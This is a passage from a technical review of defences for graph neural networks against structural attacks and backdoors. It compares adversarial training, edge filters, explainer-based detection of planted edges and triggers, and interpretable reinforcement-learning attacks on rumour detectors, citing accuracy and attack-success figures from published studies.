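| GPRGNN, ordinary | 50.8% | 61.7% | 57.0% | 54.0% |
| GPRGNN, self-training only | 63.7% | 67.6% | 65.5% | 61.8% |
| GPRGNN, self-training and adversarial training | 70.1% | 70.0% | 74.4% | 74.7% |

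The adversarially trained GPRGNN was the most accurate on all four graphs. On the clean Citeseer graph, its accuracy was 73.7%, slightly higher than the ordinary GCN's. The attack lowered the GPRGNN's accuracy by less than 4 points and the GCN's by 27.

But adversarial training accounts for only part of this gain. On Citeseer, switching from a GCN to GPRGNN added 5.5 points, self-training added another 12.9, and adversarial training added the last 6.4. On Cora, adversarial training added only 2.4 points to self-training, which could be noise because the results come from three random splits and have standard errors above 2 points. It helped most on PubMed, where it added 12.9. For the GCN, it never added more than 4 points to self-training, which supports the view that a rigid architecture limits what adversarial training can achieve.

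Adversarial training added 5.5 to 18.0 points to a self-trained GPRGNN when neither the training attack nor the test attack limited the changes to each node. These were the models that had learned to rely less on the graph. Models also tended to do best against the kind of attack they had trained on. On Citeseer, GPRGNN scored 60.9% against PR-BCD when trained with LR-BCD and 64.3% when trained with PR-BCD. Before training, a defender therefore has to decide which changes a real attacker could make. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear way to set the limit for each node without expert knowledge of the application.

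The gains were smaller on ogbn-arxiv, where all the training nodes have labels, so self-training does not apply. Adversarial training with LR-BCD lowered GPRGNN's clean accuracy from 71.9% to 70.9%. It raised accuracy under a 5% LR-BCD attack from 54.6% to 55.9%, but lowered it under a 10% PR-BCD attack from 50.3% to 48.4%. APPNP's accuracy under a 10% LR-BCD attack rose more, from 48.4% to 54.0%.

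A better attack could lower all of these figures, so Gosch and colleagues also computed certificates, which guarantee robustness against every attack of a certain size. They ran each model on 100,000 randomly altered copies of the graph, took the majority vote for each node, and calculated how many edge changes the vote was guaranteed to withstand, at a 5% significance level. On Citeseer, the vote was correct and guaranteed to withstand any three added edges for 69% of nodes with the adversarially trained GPRGNN, 62% with the Soft Median, 44% with the ordinary GPRGNN and 2% with the GCN. The guarantee covers only the vote, which takes far more computation than a single prediction.

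### The 2026 benchmark

The benchmark that Ngo and colleagues published in May 2026 is a much larger comparison of defences, but it leaves out adversarial training. They excluded it because it needs the clean graph, which a defender usually doesn't have after a poisoning attack. The results therefore can't be used to rank adversarial training against other defences.

Ngo and colleagues tested nine defences on five random splits of each dataset and repeated the attacks three times per split. Each time they attacked 50 nodes: the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the most confident predictions, the ten with the least confident predictions, and ten chosen at random.

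GNNGuard, which drops edges between dissimilar nodes, did best on the three citation graphs. Attacks that changed one edge made it misclassify an average of 5.0% of targets in evasion and 5.9% in poisoning. On the heterophilous graph Chameleon, no attack changed any of its predictions, because it had deleted every edge in the graph. The benchmark targets only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so the misclassification rate doesn't measure how much accuracy a defence loses by ignoring the graph.

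The simple attack that chooses edges from node degrees and features did surprisingly well against the defences, with the highest misclassification rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings on the citation graphs, ahead of attacks that use gradients and surrogate models. Ngo and colleagues suggest that the defences are built for optimised attacks and generalise poorly to cruder ones. The more elaborate attacks were also at a disadvantage because they were designed to mislead ordinary GNNs. The benchmark includes an adaptive version of PR-BCD, which made little difference, but it deliberately leaves out attacks designed to get around a particular defence.

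### Attacks designed for the defence

Testing a defence without adaptive attacks can make it look much more robust than it is. Mujkanovic and colleagues surveyed 49 defences and found that almost none of their developers had tried adaptive attacks. Developers usually attacked an ordinary GCN and reused the altered graph against the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues chose seven popular defences of different types before running any experiments, then designed attacks for each one. The defences were on average 40% less robust against these attacks than against the reused ones, and almost half did worse than an undefended GCN.

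Mujkanovic and colleagues plotted accuracy against the attack budget for attacks on the whole graph, and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of an MLP. The measurement stops where the two meet, since beyond that point a defender would do better to discard the graph. They tuned both the defences and the GCN for robustness, so poor default settings can't explain the results.

The worst failure was SVD-GCN, which simplifies the adjacency matrix before the GCN uses it. This filters out much of what Nettack adds, so the defence looked strong against Nettack. It also makes gradients unstable, which hinders attacks aimed directly at the defence. Mujkanovic and colleagues planned their attack using an approximation with more stable gradients, and SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% when the attack could change up to 2% of the edges. They took about three days to develop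 the first working version of this attack, and half an hour for the one against another defence, Jaccard-GCN.

GNNGuard was also among the seven, but besides the Soft Median, only GRAND, which trains on randomly altered features, kept a clear advantage over the GCN, and only in some settings. GNNGuard's first place in the 2026 benchmark is therefore evidence of how it copes with attackers who don't know about it, but offers little evidence of how it copes with those who do.

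Mujkanovic and colleagues also left out adversarial training, so the main evidence for it is still Gosch and colleagues' study. Their test attacks were adaptive because they used the defended model's own gradients. However, the attacks closely resembled those used in training, and a very different attack might do more damage.

### Two cases from computer security

In security applications, defenders often harden a model by adding attacked examples to its training data. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Semantics-preserving Reinforcement Learning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection*, did this with detectors that represent a program as a graph, with blocks of instructions as nodes and the possible paths between them as edges. They trained two kinds of GNN using 8,000 benign and malicious Windows programs, then disguised the malware by adding instructions that don't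 affect what it does. This changes the node features but not the edges, so it isn't a structural attack. The table shows how often the malware evaded detection before and after they retrained the detectors on the disguised programs.

| How the attack chose the instructions | Before, basic GCN | Before, DGCNN | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 45% | 72% | 2% |
| By accumulating insertions step by step | over 90% | over 90% | 16% |
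| With gradients | 41% | 83% | 0.7% |
| With reinforcement learning | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Retraining nearly eliminated two of the attacks and greatly weakened a third, while detection accuracy stayed similar. The strongest attack still worked 85% of the time, so the defence would have looked successful if the researchers had tested only the other three. Retraining on a collection of known attacks is also weaker in principle than the min-max loop, which creates a new attack each time the weights change.

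Galli and colleagues applied a similar approach to network intrusion detection in late 2025, using the same two datasets as in their test of explainers. To imitate an attacker who adds harmless traffic, they took benign flows, replaced the source and destination, and trained the detectors on the result. The hardened detectors did better both on clean traffic and under structural attack. They are a useful baseline for defences that use an explainer.

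### What a fair comparison requires

A guided defence and the adversarially trained baseline it is compared with should use the same architecture, data splits and self-training. Otherwise, the guided defence could score higher for reasons unrelated to its explanations. On Citeseer, for example, the self-trained GPRGNN was 7.5 points more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained GCN, even though it had never trained on an attacked graph. For evasion attacks, the training graph should also exclude the test nodes.

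Both defences need the same budget for training attacks and the same limits for each node. The experimenter should also test them against attacks over a range of budgets, because a single budget may favour one of them. Equal compute is harder to arrange, because adversarial training uses its extra compute on attack steps, while a guided defence may have to run an explainer on thousands of nodes. In the benchmark of Ngo and colleagues, the average time to train a defence on PubMed ranged from 2 seconds to 77 minutes. If the guided defence takes longer, the experimenter could give adversarial training more attack steps or more training rounds.

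Both defences should be tested with adaptive attacks. For a guided defence, this means the attacker knows which explainer the defence uses and how the defence acts on the explainer's scores, and can look for changes that the explainer ranks as unimportant. Passing a test with reused attacks is not enough, although Mujkanovic and colleagues offer their collection of altered graphs as a quick way to rule out weak defences.

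Evaluations of adversarial training need to report clean accuracy and the accuracy of an MLP alongside robust accuracy. On Squirrel, a graph of linked Wikipedia pages, Gosch and colleagues' adversarially trained GPRGNN scored 34% under attack, compared with 16% for an ordinary GCN, but it scored 38% on the clean graph, compared with 42% for the GCN. Which model is better depends on how likely an attack is.

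The experimenter should repeat everything with several random seeds and data splits, since the gains from adversarial training are sometimes no larger than the variation between runs. They should also test a version of the guided defence that uses random scores instead of the explainer's. For intrusion detection, they would train one detector on benign flows that Integrated Gradients ranks highly and another on the same number of benign flows picked at random. Both detectors would get the same amount of extra training data, so any difference between them would come from the explainer.

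## Finding and removing edges or triggers that an attacker has planted

Adversarial training prepares a model for altered graphs but doesn't remove the alterations. A defender can also try to find and delete the planted edges. If a planted edge caused a wrong prediction, an explainer should rank it highly, and deleting it should correct the prediction.

In the toy classifier, the planted edge to d lowers the mean to −0.12 and makes the prediction "negative". The table shows what happens if the defender then deletes one edge.

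| Edge deleted after the attack | New mean | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| to d (planted) | 0.225 | positive |
| to c | 0.05 | positive |
| to b | −0.275 | negative |
| to a | −0.4 | negative |

Deleting the planted edge raises the mean the most, so an explainer that looks for support for "negative" would rank that edge first. But deleting the original edge to c also corrects the prediction, so a corrected prediction doesn't prove that the defender removed the planted edge. The defender also has to know that the prediction is wrong, because on the clean graph the same procedure would delete the edge to a and cause an error.

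An explainer can't find edges that the attacker deleted, because it ranks only the edges still in the graph. After a poisoning attack, the defender also has to retrain the model on the cleaned graph.

### Inspecting nodes attacked by Nettack

In *Jointly Attacking Graph Neural Network and its Explanations*, Fan, Jin and colleagues (2021) tested whether GNNExplainer ranks planted edges highly. They trained a two-layer GCN on Cora and on Citeseer, used Nettack to add edges to 40 target nodes of each degree, and then ran GNNExplainer on the resulting predictions. About 95% of the attacks succeeded.

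The rankings were scored with NDCG, which is 1 if all the planted edges come first and falls as they move down the list. Planted edges below the top 15 add nothing to the score. For low-degree nodes the score was around 0.4, which is what a single planted edge would get if it came fourth or fifth.

Fan and colleagues took this as a sign that GNNExplainer can serve as an inspection tool. Their later experiments also cover ACM, a graph of papers linked by shared authors. These experiments allow a stricter test because they include a random attack, which joins the target to random nodes of the class the attacker wants the model to predict. The gradient attack in the table instead picks the edges that most increase the score of that class.

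| Graph | Attack | Attack success | Planted edges in the top 15 | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Random | 63% | 55% | 0.34 |
| Cora | Nettack | 100% | 64% | 0.36 |
| Cora | Gradient | 100% | 73% | 0.43 |
| Citeseer | Random | 56% | 64% | 0.39 |
| Citeseer | Nettack | 99% | 66% | 0.38 |
| Citeseer | Gradient | 100% | 75% | 0.47 |
| ACM | Random | 64% | 34% | 0.37 |
| ACM | Nettack | 98% | 44% | 0.47 |
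| ACM | Gradient | 100% | 38% | 0.38 |

GNNExplainer found most of the planted edges on the two citation graphs, but it found randomly planted edges almost as easily as those chosen by Nettack. Nettack's edges caused errors far more often, so the gap should be larger if GNNExplainer were picking out the edges responsible for the errors. PGExplainer separated the two kinds of edge better on Citeseer, with 41% of Nettack's edges and 27% of the random ones in its top 15, but it missed more of both than GNNExplainer did.

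Simply listing the target's own edges would have worked better than GNNExplainer in this experiment. The list would have included every planted edge, because they all touched the target. About half of the list would have been planted, because the attacker could add as many edges as the target already had. In the Nettack attacks on Cora, only 13% of GNNExplainer's top 15 edges were planted, or about two per node. Listing the target's edges would fail against an attacker who alters edges further away, but the experiment didn't include such attacks.

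Fan and colleagues also didn't delete the top-ranked edges to see whether the predictions recovered. They then designed an attack that hides its edges from the explainer.

### Deleting what the explainer finds

Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *GISExplainer*, tried to repair the predictions. Their explainer builds a connected subgraph one edge at a time, always adding the edge that most increases the subgraph's importance. It uses Shapley values to compute this importance from how groups of edges act together, including groups that work against the prediction as well as those that support it.

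They attacked ten test nodes in each of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed with Nettack and with RL-S2V, a reinforcement-learning attack. They ran several explainers on the wrong predictions and treated each explanatory subgraph as the suspect region. They then removed perturbations from that region using a rule based on local smoothness, the tendency of connected nodes to be similar, and ran the GNN again on the restored graphs.

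Accuracy rose, but Xian and colleagues show the gains only in a chart and don't state the accuracy before and after for each explainer. Each graph has ten target nodes, so a single node changes that graph's accuracy by ten percentage points, and small differences between explainers mean little.

It is also unclear how much the explainers contributed. A smoothness rule can remove many planted edges by itself, because attackers mostly join dissimilar nodes. Separating the two effects would require applying the same rule to the target's whole neighbourhood and to a random subgraph of the same size.

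### Filters that need no explainer

Several defences score edges directly from the graph. The oldest is the Jaccard filter, which Wu, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2019 in the same paper that used Integrated Gradients to choose attacks. If $W_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, the filter scores the edge between $u$ and $v$ as

$$J_{uv} = \frac{|W_u \cap W_v|}{|W_u \cup W_v|}$$

and deletes it if the score is below a threshold. Two papers with 20 words each, 8 of them shared, score 8/32, or 0.25. Two papers with no words in common score 0.

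GNNGuard compares neighbouring nodes' representations, rather than their raw features, at each layer of the GNN. It drops the least similar neighbours and gives more weight to the rest.

A more recent filter does not assume that neighbours should be similar. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KCES*, score each edge by how much its removal changes a measure of how hard the graph is to learn from. They first average each node's features with its neighbours' in the same way as a GCN, giving a vector $\tilde{x}_i$ for each node, and compare every pair of nodes:

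$$H_{ij} = \frac{\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j\,\big(\pi - \arccos(\tilde{x}_i^\top \tilde{x}_j)\big)}{2\pi}$$

With $N$ nodes and a vector of labels $y$, the graph's kernel complexity is

$$\text{GKC}(H) = \frac{2\, y^\top H^{-1} y}{N}$$

KCES gets its labels from a clustering algorithm, so it needs neither true labels nor a trained model. Complexity is low when nodes with similar vectors have similar labels. KCES scores each edge by the absolute difference between the graph's complexity with and without that edge. It then deletes a fixed share of the edges, starting with the highest scores.

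Jia and colleagues prove that lower complexity gives a tighter upper bound on the test error of a wide two-layer GNN. But this doesn't show that high-scoring edges are harmful, because the score is an absolute value, and an edge can score highly whether removing it would lower or raise the complexity. The evidence for deleting these edges is therefore experimental.

The table gives the accuracy of a GCN after applying each filter. Metattack could change 25% of the edges, and Nettack targeted nodes with a degree above ten.

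| Graph and attack | No filter | Jaccard | GNNGuard | KCES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, clean | 83.7% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 84.0% |
| Cora, Nettack | 57.8% | 76.7% | 62.7% | 82.2% |
| Cora, Metattack | 53.1% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| PubMed, clean | 85.7% | 86.2% | 84.5% | 86.2% |
| PubMed, Nettack | 66.7% | 85.5% | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| PubMed, Metattack | 46.1% | 84.2% | 83.4% | 86.5% |

KCES nearly eliminated the damage on both graphs. It also raised accuracy under Metattack from 63.1% to 82.7% on the graph of political blogs, where the nodes have no features for the other two filters to compare.

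Jia and colleagues included a control that the explainer studies lack. They deleted the same number of edges at random, and also tried deleting the lowest-scoring edges. Deleting high-scoring edges worked best, followed by random deletion and then deleting low-scoring edges, so the score does help identify which edges do harm.

KCES is not very selective, though. The best pruning ratio was 25% on Cora and 75% on PubMed. If an attacker increases the number of edges in a graph by 25%, planted edges make up only a fifth of the total, so at least 73% of the edges KCES deleted from PubMed must have been original. Accuracy hardly suffered, which suggests that the GCN didn't need most of PubMed's edges. Jia and colleagues don't report the accuracy of an MLP, which would show how much of the result depends on the remaining edges.

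None of these attacks took KCES into account. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that adaptive attacks greatly weakened the Jaccard filter and GNNGuard, so KCES needs to be tested against adaptive attacks too. KCES was also not compared with any explainer-based filter, so for attacks on single edges there is no good evidence that an explainer finds planted edges better than these simpler scores.

### Detecting backdoored graphs by fidelity

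Backdoors should suit explainers better, because a backdoored model relies heavily on the trigger.

Jiang and Li (2022), in *Defending Against Backdoor Attack on Graph Nerual Network by Explainability*, built the first defence on this idea, for graph classification. They used Integrated Gradients to find the most important edges in each graph, then computed

$$\text{ES} = \underbrace{\big(p(G) - p(G \setminus G_S)\big)}_{\text{fidelity}} - \underbrace{\big(p(G) - p(G_S)\big)}_{\text{infidelity}}$$

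where $p$ is the model's probability for its original prediction and $G_S$ is the explanatory subgraph. Suppose the probability is 0.95 for a backdoored graph, 0.10 without the trigger and 0.93 with only the trigger. The explainability score, ES, is then 0.85 − 0.02 = 0.83. In a clean graph the evidence is more spread out. If the three probabilities are 0.90, 0.60 and 0.70, the score is only 0.10.

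The defender computes ES for a small set of graphs known to be clean and uses the highest value as the threshold. If a new graph scores higher, the defender deletes its most important edges and classifies it again. The defender deletes fewer edges when a few account for most of the importance, because this suggests a smaller trigger, and more when the importance is spread more evenly.

On MUTAG, with a trigger 20% the size of an average graph, the defence cut the attack's success rate from 77% to 5%. Accuracy fell by only 4 percentage points on clean graphs from AIDS, a dataset of molecules tested against HIV. Most of the backdoored graphs that the defence missed were sparse. In a sparse graph almost every edge matters, so a trigger stands out less and deleting edges does more harm.

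The score did much worse in a later test. In *XGBD*, Guan, Du and Liu (2023) found that its AUC was 0.54 to 0.66. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a random backdoored graph as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. *XGBD* used GNNExplainer, whereas Jiang and Li had used Integrated Gradients, so the change of explainer may account for some of the difference.

XGBD does not need clean graphs to set a threshold. It trains a helper model on the suspect dataset, extracts a very small explanatory subgraph from each training graph, adds the neighbouring nodes, and measures the model's loss on the result. If the subgraph contains a trigger, the trigger is enough for the model to make a confident prediction, so the loss stays near zero. Such a small subgraph of a clean graph should leave out some of the evidence the model needs, so the loss should be higher.

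The AUC ranged from 0.74 to 0.96 across three datasets and three attacks. Guan and colleagues also report accuracies of 92% to 98%, but only 10% of the training graphs were backdoored, so calling every graph clean would have been 90% accurate.

Explanations helped on some datasets but not others. In one experiment on MUTAG, using explanatory subgraphs raised the AUC from 0.81 to 0.92. On AIDS, a detector that simply flagged the graphs with the lowest training loss had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.84, at least as good as XGBD's 0.74 to 0.84.

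### Seven metrics of the explanation process

XGBD and the method of Jiang and Li both depend on the explainer returning most of the trigger, but Downer, Wang and Wang (2024) found in *Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* that it often doesn't. In one MUTAG graph, GNNExplainer kept all six trigger edges and no nodes from outside the trigger. In a protein graph, it mixed parts of the trigger with clean nodes and edges, and in a graph from the citation dataset DBLP, it kept the trigger's nodes but dropped most of its edges. PGExplainer and CaptumExplainer, a tool built on a general library of attribution methods, were similarly inconsistent.

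They therefore looked for traces of a trigger in the whole explanation process. They computed seven metrics for each graph:

| Metric | Definition | Expected in a backdoored graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The model's highest class probability on the explanatory subgraph alone | Higher |
| Explainability score | Fidelity minus infidelity, from the full set of class probabilities | Higher |
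| Connectivity | Edges between the subgraph's nodes in the original graph, divided by the number of those nodes | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | Variance of the node degrees in the subgraph | Higher |
| Degree variance | Variance of the node degrees in the whole graph | Higher |
| Elbow | The round of GNNExplainer's optimisation in which its loss falls most | Earlier |
| Curvature | The share of the total fall in loss reached at the elbow | Higher |

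The last two metrics are based on the idea that GNNExplainer should find a strong trigger quickly. With small triggers the pattern reversed, so Downer and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each of these metrics was from its clean average.

The detector sets each metric's threshold using clean graphs. A metric counts as positive if it is above the 75th percentile of the clean values, or below the 25th if a trigger is expected to lower it. The detector flags a graph when enough metrics are positive, and Downer and colleagues recommend requiring at least two.

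They tested it with three types of GNN on three molecular or protein datasets, two film datasets and DBLP. Some of the attacks were harder to detect than the random triggers described earlier. Clean-label attacks plant triggers only in graphs that already have the target label, motif attacks use small patterns that occur naturally, and TRAP computes different edge changes for each graph. The low-importance attack is the one Xu and colleagues designed with GNNExplainer.

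The table gives the average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged graphs that are backdoored with the share of backdoored graphs that the detector flags.

| Attack | Seven metrics, two required | Explainability score alone | XGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random trigger | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Clean-label | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Motif | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Low-importance | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
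| Adaptive | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The combination beat both earlier methods on every type of attack. It still performed fairly well with fewer clean graphs, and scored 0.76 against random triggers when it had only 20.

The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because F1 depends on how many of the tested graphs are backdoored. When the detector required all seven metrics, it flagged almost nothing, so its accuracy was close to the share of clean graphs. That accuracy was 53% for random triggers and 13% for clean-label attacks, which implies that nearly half the tested graphs were backdoored in the first case and almost 90% in the second, although the attacks poisoned only 20% of the training data. Flagging every graph would have given an F1 of at most about 0.64 against random triggers, well below the detector's 0.79, but around 0.9 against clean-label attacks, which is higher than the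 detector's score.

The adaptive attack trains a second GNN to choose trigger edges that GNNExplainer will score as unimportant, while training a surrogate classifier on the poisoned graphs. The attack lowered the detector's F1 score only modestly. However, it minimises the weights in GNNExplainer's mask, not the detector's seven metrics. One metric, the degree variance of the whole graph, doesn't depend on the explainer. An attack that optimised directly against the detector's thresholds would be a harder test.

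### Removing triggers attached to single nodes

In node classification, the attacker usually attaches a small trigger subgraph to each node they want the model to misclassify. *E-SAGE* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested the complete procedure of explaining, deleting and reclassifying in this setting.

Before the model classifies a node, E-SAGE scores the edges around it with Integrated Gradients. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, it deletes that edge and recomputes the scores, stopping when no edge is above the threshold or when it has deleted about a quarter of the node's edges. It can always delete at least one. The threshold falls from about 0.8 to 0.45 as the node's degree rises:

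$$\beta = 0.45 + \frac{0.35}{1 + e^{1.2(\text{degree} - 3.5)}}$$

Low-degree nodes get a higher threshold because each honest edge matters more to them.

The repetition is necessary because one planted edge can mask the effect of another. In the toy classifier, if the attacker adds d and a second node like it, deleting either edge alone leaves the prediction "negative", so a test for a single decisive edge would find neither. Yuan and colleagues saw this masking in a real GNN when an attack attached three subgraphs to one node.

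They compared E-SAGE with Prune, which deletes edges between nodes with low cosine similarity. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over three types of GNN.

| Graph and attack | No defence | Prune | E-SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GTA | 95.0% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Cora, UGBA | 80.1% | 75.8% | 6.1% |
| PubMed, GTA | 90.0% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| PubMed, UGBA | 93.2% | 92.9% | 6.4% |
| Flickr, GTA | 98.6% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
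| Flickr, UGBA | 97.6% | 97.7% | 0.1% |

The similarity filter was nearly as good as E-SAGE on Cora and slightly better on PubMed against GTA, an attack that optimises a trigger for each target. It was useless against UGBA, but E-SAGE still worked, raising accuracy on Cora from 15% with no defence to 80%.

This is some of the best evidence for using an explainer, because a trigger can be made to look like its surroundings but still has to influence the prediction. The comparison favours E-SAGE, though, because UGBA's designers optimised it to get past similarity filters, while the study included no attack designed to get past E-SAGE. An attacker who knew E-SAGE's rules could try to spread the influence over several edges that each stay below the threshold, or plant more edges than it is allowed to delete.

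Newer defences look for triggers without a standard explainer. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) presents *SimGuard*, which trains a detector to separate triggers from clean nodes. It relies on the finding that the triggers of existing attacks are unusually similar to one another.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, start from what any successful trigger must do. To change a prediction it needs enough influence, which can come from a few powerful nodes or from many weak ones working together. Their defence, PRAETORIAN, measures both. For the first, it masks the features of node $i$, runs the model again, and averages the change in the predictions for its neighbours:

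$$\text{influence of } i = \frac{1}{d_i}\sum_{j \text{ next to } i} \big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_j, q_j) + D_{\text{JS}}(p_j, q_j)\big]$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of neighbours, $p_j$ and $q_j$ are the class probabilities for neighbour $j$ before and after masking, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ and $D_{\text{JS}}$ are two standard measures of how distributions differ. This resembles explanation by deletion, but it starts from the possible cause instead of the prediction, so the defender doesn't have to choose a suspicious prediction first.

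For the second, PRAETORIAN trains another network to reconstruct masked node features from their surroundings. Nodes in a large trigger tend to be easy to reconstruct because the trigger follows a regular pattern. PRAETORIAN combines the two scores, removes the suspected triggers and victims from the training graph, and trains a new model, penalising it for giving those nodes the attacker's label.

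Across four datasets, this method reduced the average attack success rate to 0.55% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.62 percentage points. It found 91.2% of all trigger nodes, and 98.6% of the nodes it identified as triggers were correct. Yang and colleagues compared it with other defences, including GNNGuard and a similarity filter but not E-SAGE. Those defences left an average attack success rate of at least 20%.

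They also tried five adaptive attacks. On Cora, attackers could still succeed at least 80% of the time under random disruption, but only by adding many trigger nodes, which visibly changed the graph and usually lowered clean accuracy. Clean-label versions had a success rate of at most 18.1%. These tests are more thorough than E-SAGE's, and they suggest that measuring influence is a sound way to detect triggers even without an explainer.

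### Choosing what to inspect and paying for it

Fan et al. and Xian et al. ran their explainers on nodes that they themselves had attacked. A real defender has to search a large number of predictions, most of them unaffected by an attack, so even a good detector produces many false alarms. For example, if 1% of 10,000 graphs contain a trigger, a detector that flags 90% of those and 5% of the clean graphs will flag 90 backdoored graphs and 495 clean ones.

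Methods that set their threshold from clean examples, such as Jiang and Li's and Downer and colleagues', need a trusted dataset that resembles the suspect one. Each metric in Downer and colleagues' method also counts about a quarter of clean graphs as positive by design, so the detector limits false alarms by requiring more than one positive metric.

Explaining every node or graph avoids having to choose which ones to check, but it can take a long time. Guan and colleagues found that XGBD took 23 seconds per AIDS graph with SubgraphX. At that rate, all 2,000 graphs would take about 13 hours, compared with 21 minutes with PGExplainer, and XGBD's results were similar with both. E-SAGE took 2.43 seconds per node on ogbn-arxiv, even after it limited the number of neighbours it considered, so checking all 169,343 papers would take almost five days. GISExplainer is slower still. Its average explanation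 time for five Cora nodes was 3,154 seconds, or 53 minutes.

A defence that inspects every node will also delete legitimate edges. On clean Cora, E-SAGE lowered accuracy from 82.9% to 77.7%, while the similarity filter lowered it only to 80.3%. Accuracy did not fall on PubMed or Flickr, where the scores of planted and legitimate edges barely overlapped. On Cora under UGBA, E-SAGE lowered accuracy by 5 points on clean nodes and raised it by 65 on attacked ones, so it would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 7% of the nodes were under attack.

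Fan and colleagues would leave the final decision to a person. In a fraud system, for example, a financial expert would check the edges that the explainer ranked highest before anyone deleted them. This would protect legitimate edges, but it would take up the expert's time. For 1,000 attacked nodes, at the rate GNNExplainer achieved against Nettack on Cora, the expert would have to check 15,000 edges to find about 1,900 planted ones.

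## Retraining a graph model on the weaknesses found

Removing planted edges cleans one graph but leaves the model just as vulnerable, so the defender has to repeat the work after the next attack. Retraining the model on the weaknesses found could protect it for longer.

The graph studies that come closest to retraining a model on weaknesses found through interpretability don't use a standard explainer such as GNNExplainer. Two use human-readable features to describe attacks on rumour detectors, and a third searches for links an attacker could exploit. It is often unclear whether the interpretable part of the method made the models more robust or whether retraining on any varied set of attacked graphs would have worked as well.

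### A readable attack on rumour detectors

In *Interpretable and Effective Reinforcement Learning for Attacking against Graph-based Rumor Detection* (2023), Lyu, Yang and colleagues attacked GNNs that detect rumours on Weibo and Twitter. The graphs contain users, messages and comments. The detector ranks messages by how suspicious they look, and the platform removes the top-ranked ones. The attacker controls a fifth of the users who write messages and can link these users to one another's messages, as reposting does. The attacker sees the detector's outputs but not its weights.

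The attack, AdRumor-RL, uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Here the reward is the fall in this score:

$$J = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i} \frac{w_i}{\log(r_i + 1)}$$

The sum runs over the attacker's rumours. $r_i$ is a rumour's place in the suspicion ranking, $w_i$ is its influence, and $Z$ scales the result to between 0 and 1. The score is high when influential rumours are near the top of the ranking, where the platform would remove them.

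To add an edge, the program first picks two connected parts of the graph, one with a target rumour and one with an account it controls, and then picks a node in each. At both steps it predicts the value of an option $a$ in the current graph $s$ with a linear function:

$$Q(s, a) = \theta^\top x(s, a)$$

The vector $x(s,a)$ holds hand-designed features, such as the number of nodes, the influence of the users, and how suspicious the target rumours look. Each weight in $\theta$ shows how much one feature adds to the expected reward, so a designer can read the weights as a description of what the attack exploits.

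One weakness this can reveal in the detector is that adding a link can make a rumour look less suspicious and its new neighbours more so. In one example, the program linked a rumour, A, to a user, D, and message passing then made A look less suspicious and the messages around D look more suspicious. The program chose A over another rumour because A looked more suspicious to begin with and so had more to gain. It chose D over another user because linking to D did less to expose the attacker's other rumours nearby.

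### Which features mattered

Lyu, Yang and colleagues tested the feature groups by removing them one at a time, but show the results only as learning curves. A follow-up by Lyu, Li and colleagues, *Enhancing Robustness of Graph Neural Networks on Social Media* (2024), gives a clearer list, ranking the features of AdRumor-RL's policy for five added edges on Weibo.

When the program chose which part of the graph to attack, the top three features were the highest suspicion score of any target rumour, the share of comments attached to rumours, and the average degree. When it chose which part to link to, six of the top eight features measured the influence of users and authors. The list omits the size and sign of the weights, so it doesn't show whether the attack favoured high or low influence. Many features also overlap, such as the average and maximum influence of the same users, and a linear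 model can split weight between overlapping features almost arbitrarily.

The readable policy was also a strong attack. The table compares it with the best of seven other attacks by how far each lowered the score $J$ (multiplied by 100), with 80 added edges on Weibo and 60 on Pheme, a set of Twitter conversations.

| Detector | Weibo, before attack | Best other attack | AdRumor-RL | Pheme, before attack | Best other attack | AdRumor-RL |
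|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 62.4 | −2.1 | −9.0 | 40.7 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| GAT | 63.2 | −5.9 | −10.1 | 39.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| GraphSAGE | 64.3 | −7.6 | −9.5 | 44.5 | −3.1 | −3.4 |
| CGAT | 65.0 | −2.1 | −11.7 | 38.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

CGAT had already gone through adversarial training against simulated camouflage, but its performance on Weibo still fell more than any other detector's. That training had evidently not prepared it for this attack.

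The attacks targeted messages from the detectors' training data. On Weibo, the GCN was 97% accurate on these messages and 72% accurate on new ones, so some of the weaknesses may concern messages that the detector had memorised.

Lyu, Yang and colleagues say that the weights can help designers build better detectors, but they didn't retrain or redesign one. A direct test would be to make a change the weights suggest, such as limiting how far one new link can lower a rumour's score, and compare the result with the same detector retrained on an equal number of random links.

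### Inferring what attackers want from captured attacks

The 2024 follow-up does retrain the detector. It assumes that a platform has caught some attacks and recorded the order in which the attackers added links. The method, MoE-BiEntIRL, uses these records to infer the attackers' goals, learns to imitate their attacks, and generates new attacks for training the detector.

The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for good actions, while the inverse version starts with observed actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. MoE-BiEntIRL assumes that an attacker is more likely to take an action the higher its reward. For a single type of attacker $k$, the probability of action $a$ is

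$$p(a \mid s, \theta_k) = \frac{\exp\big(\theta_k^\top f(s,a)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\theta_k^\top f(s,a')\big)}$$

where $f(s,a)$ holds the same readable features that AdRumor-RL uses, and the sum covers the other actions the attacker could have taken. In practice, the method estimates this sum from a sample of actions.

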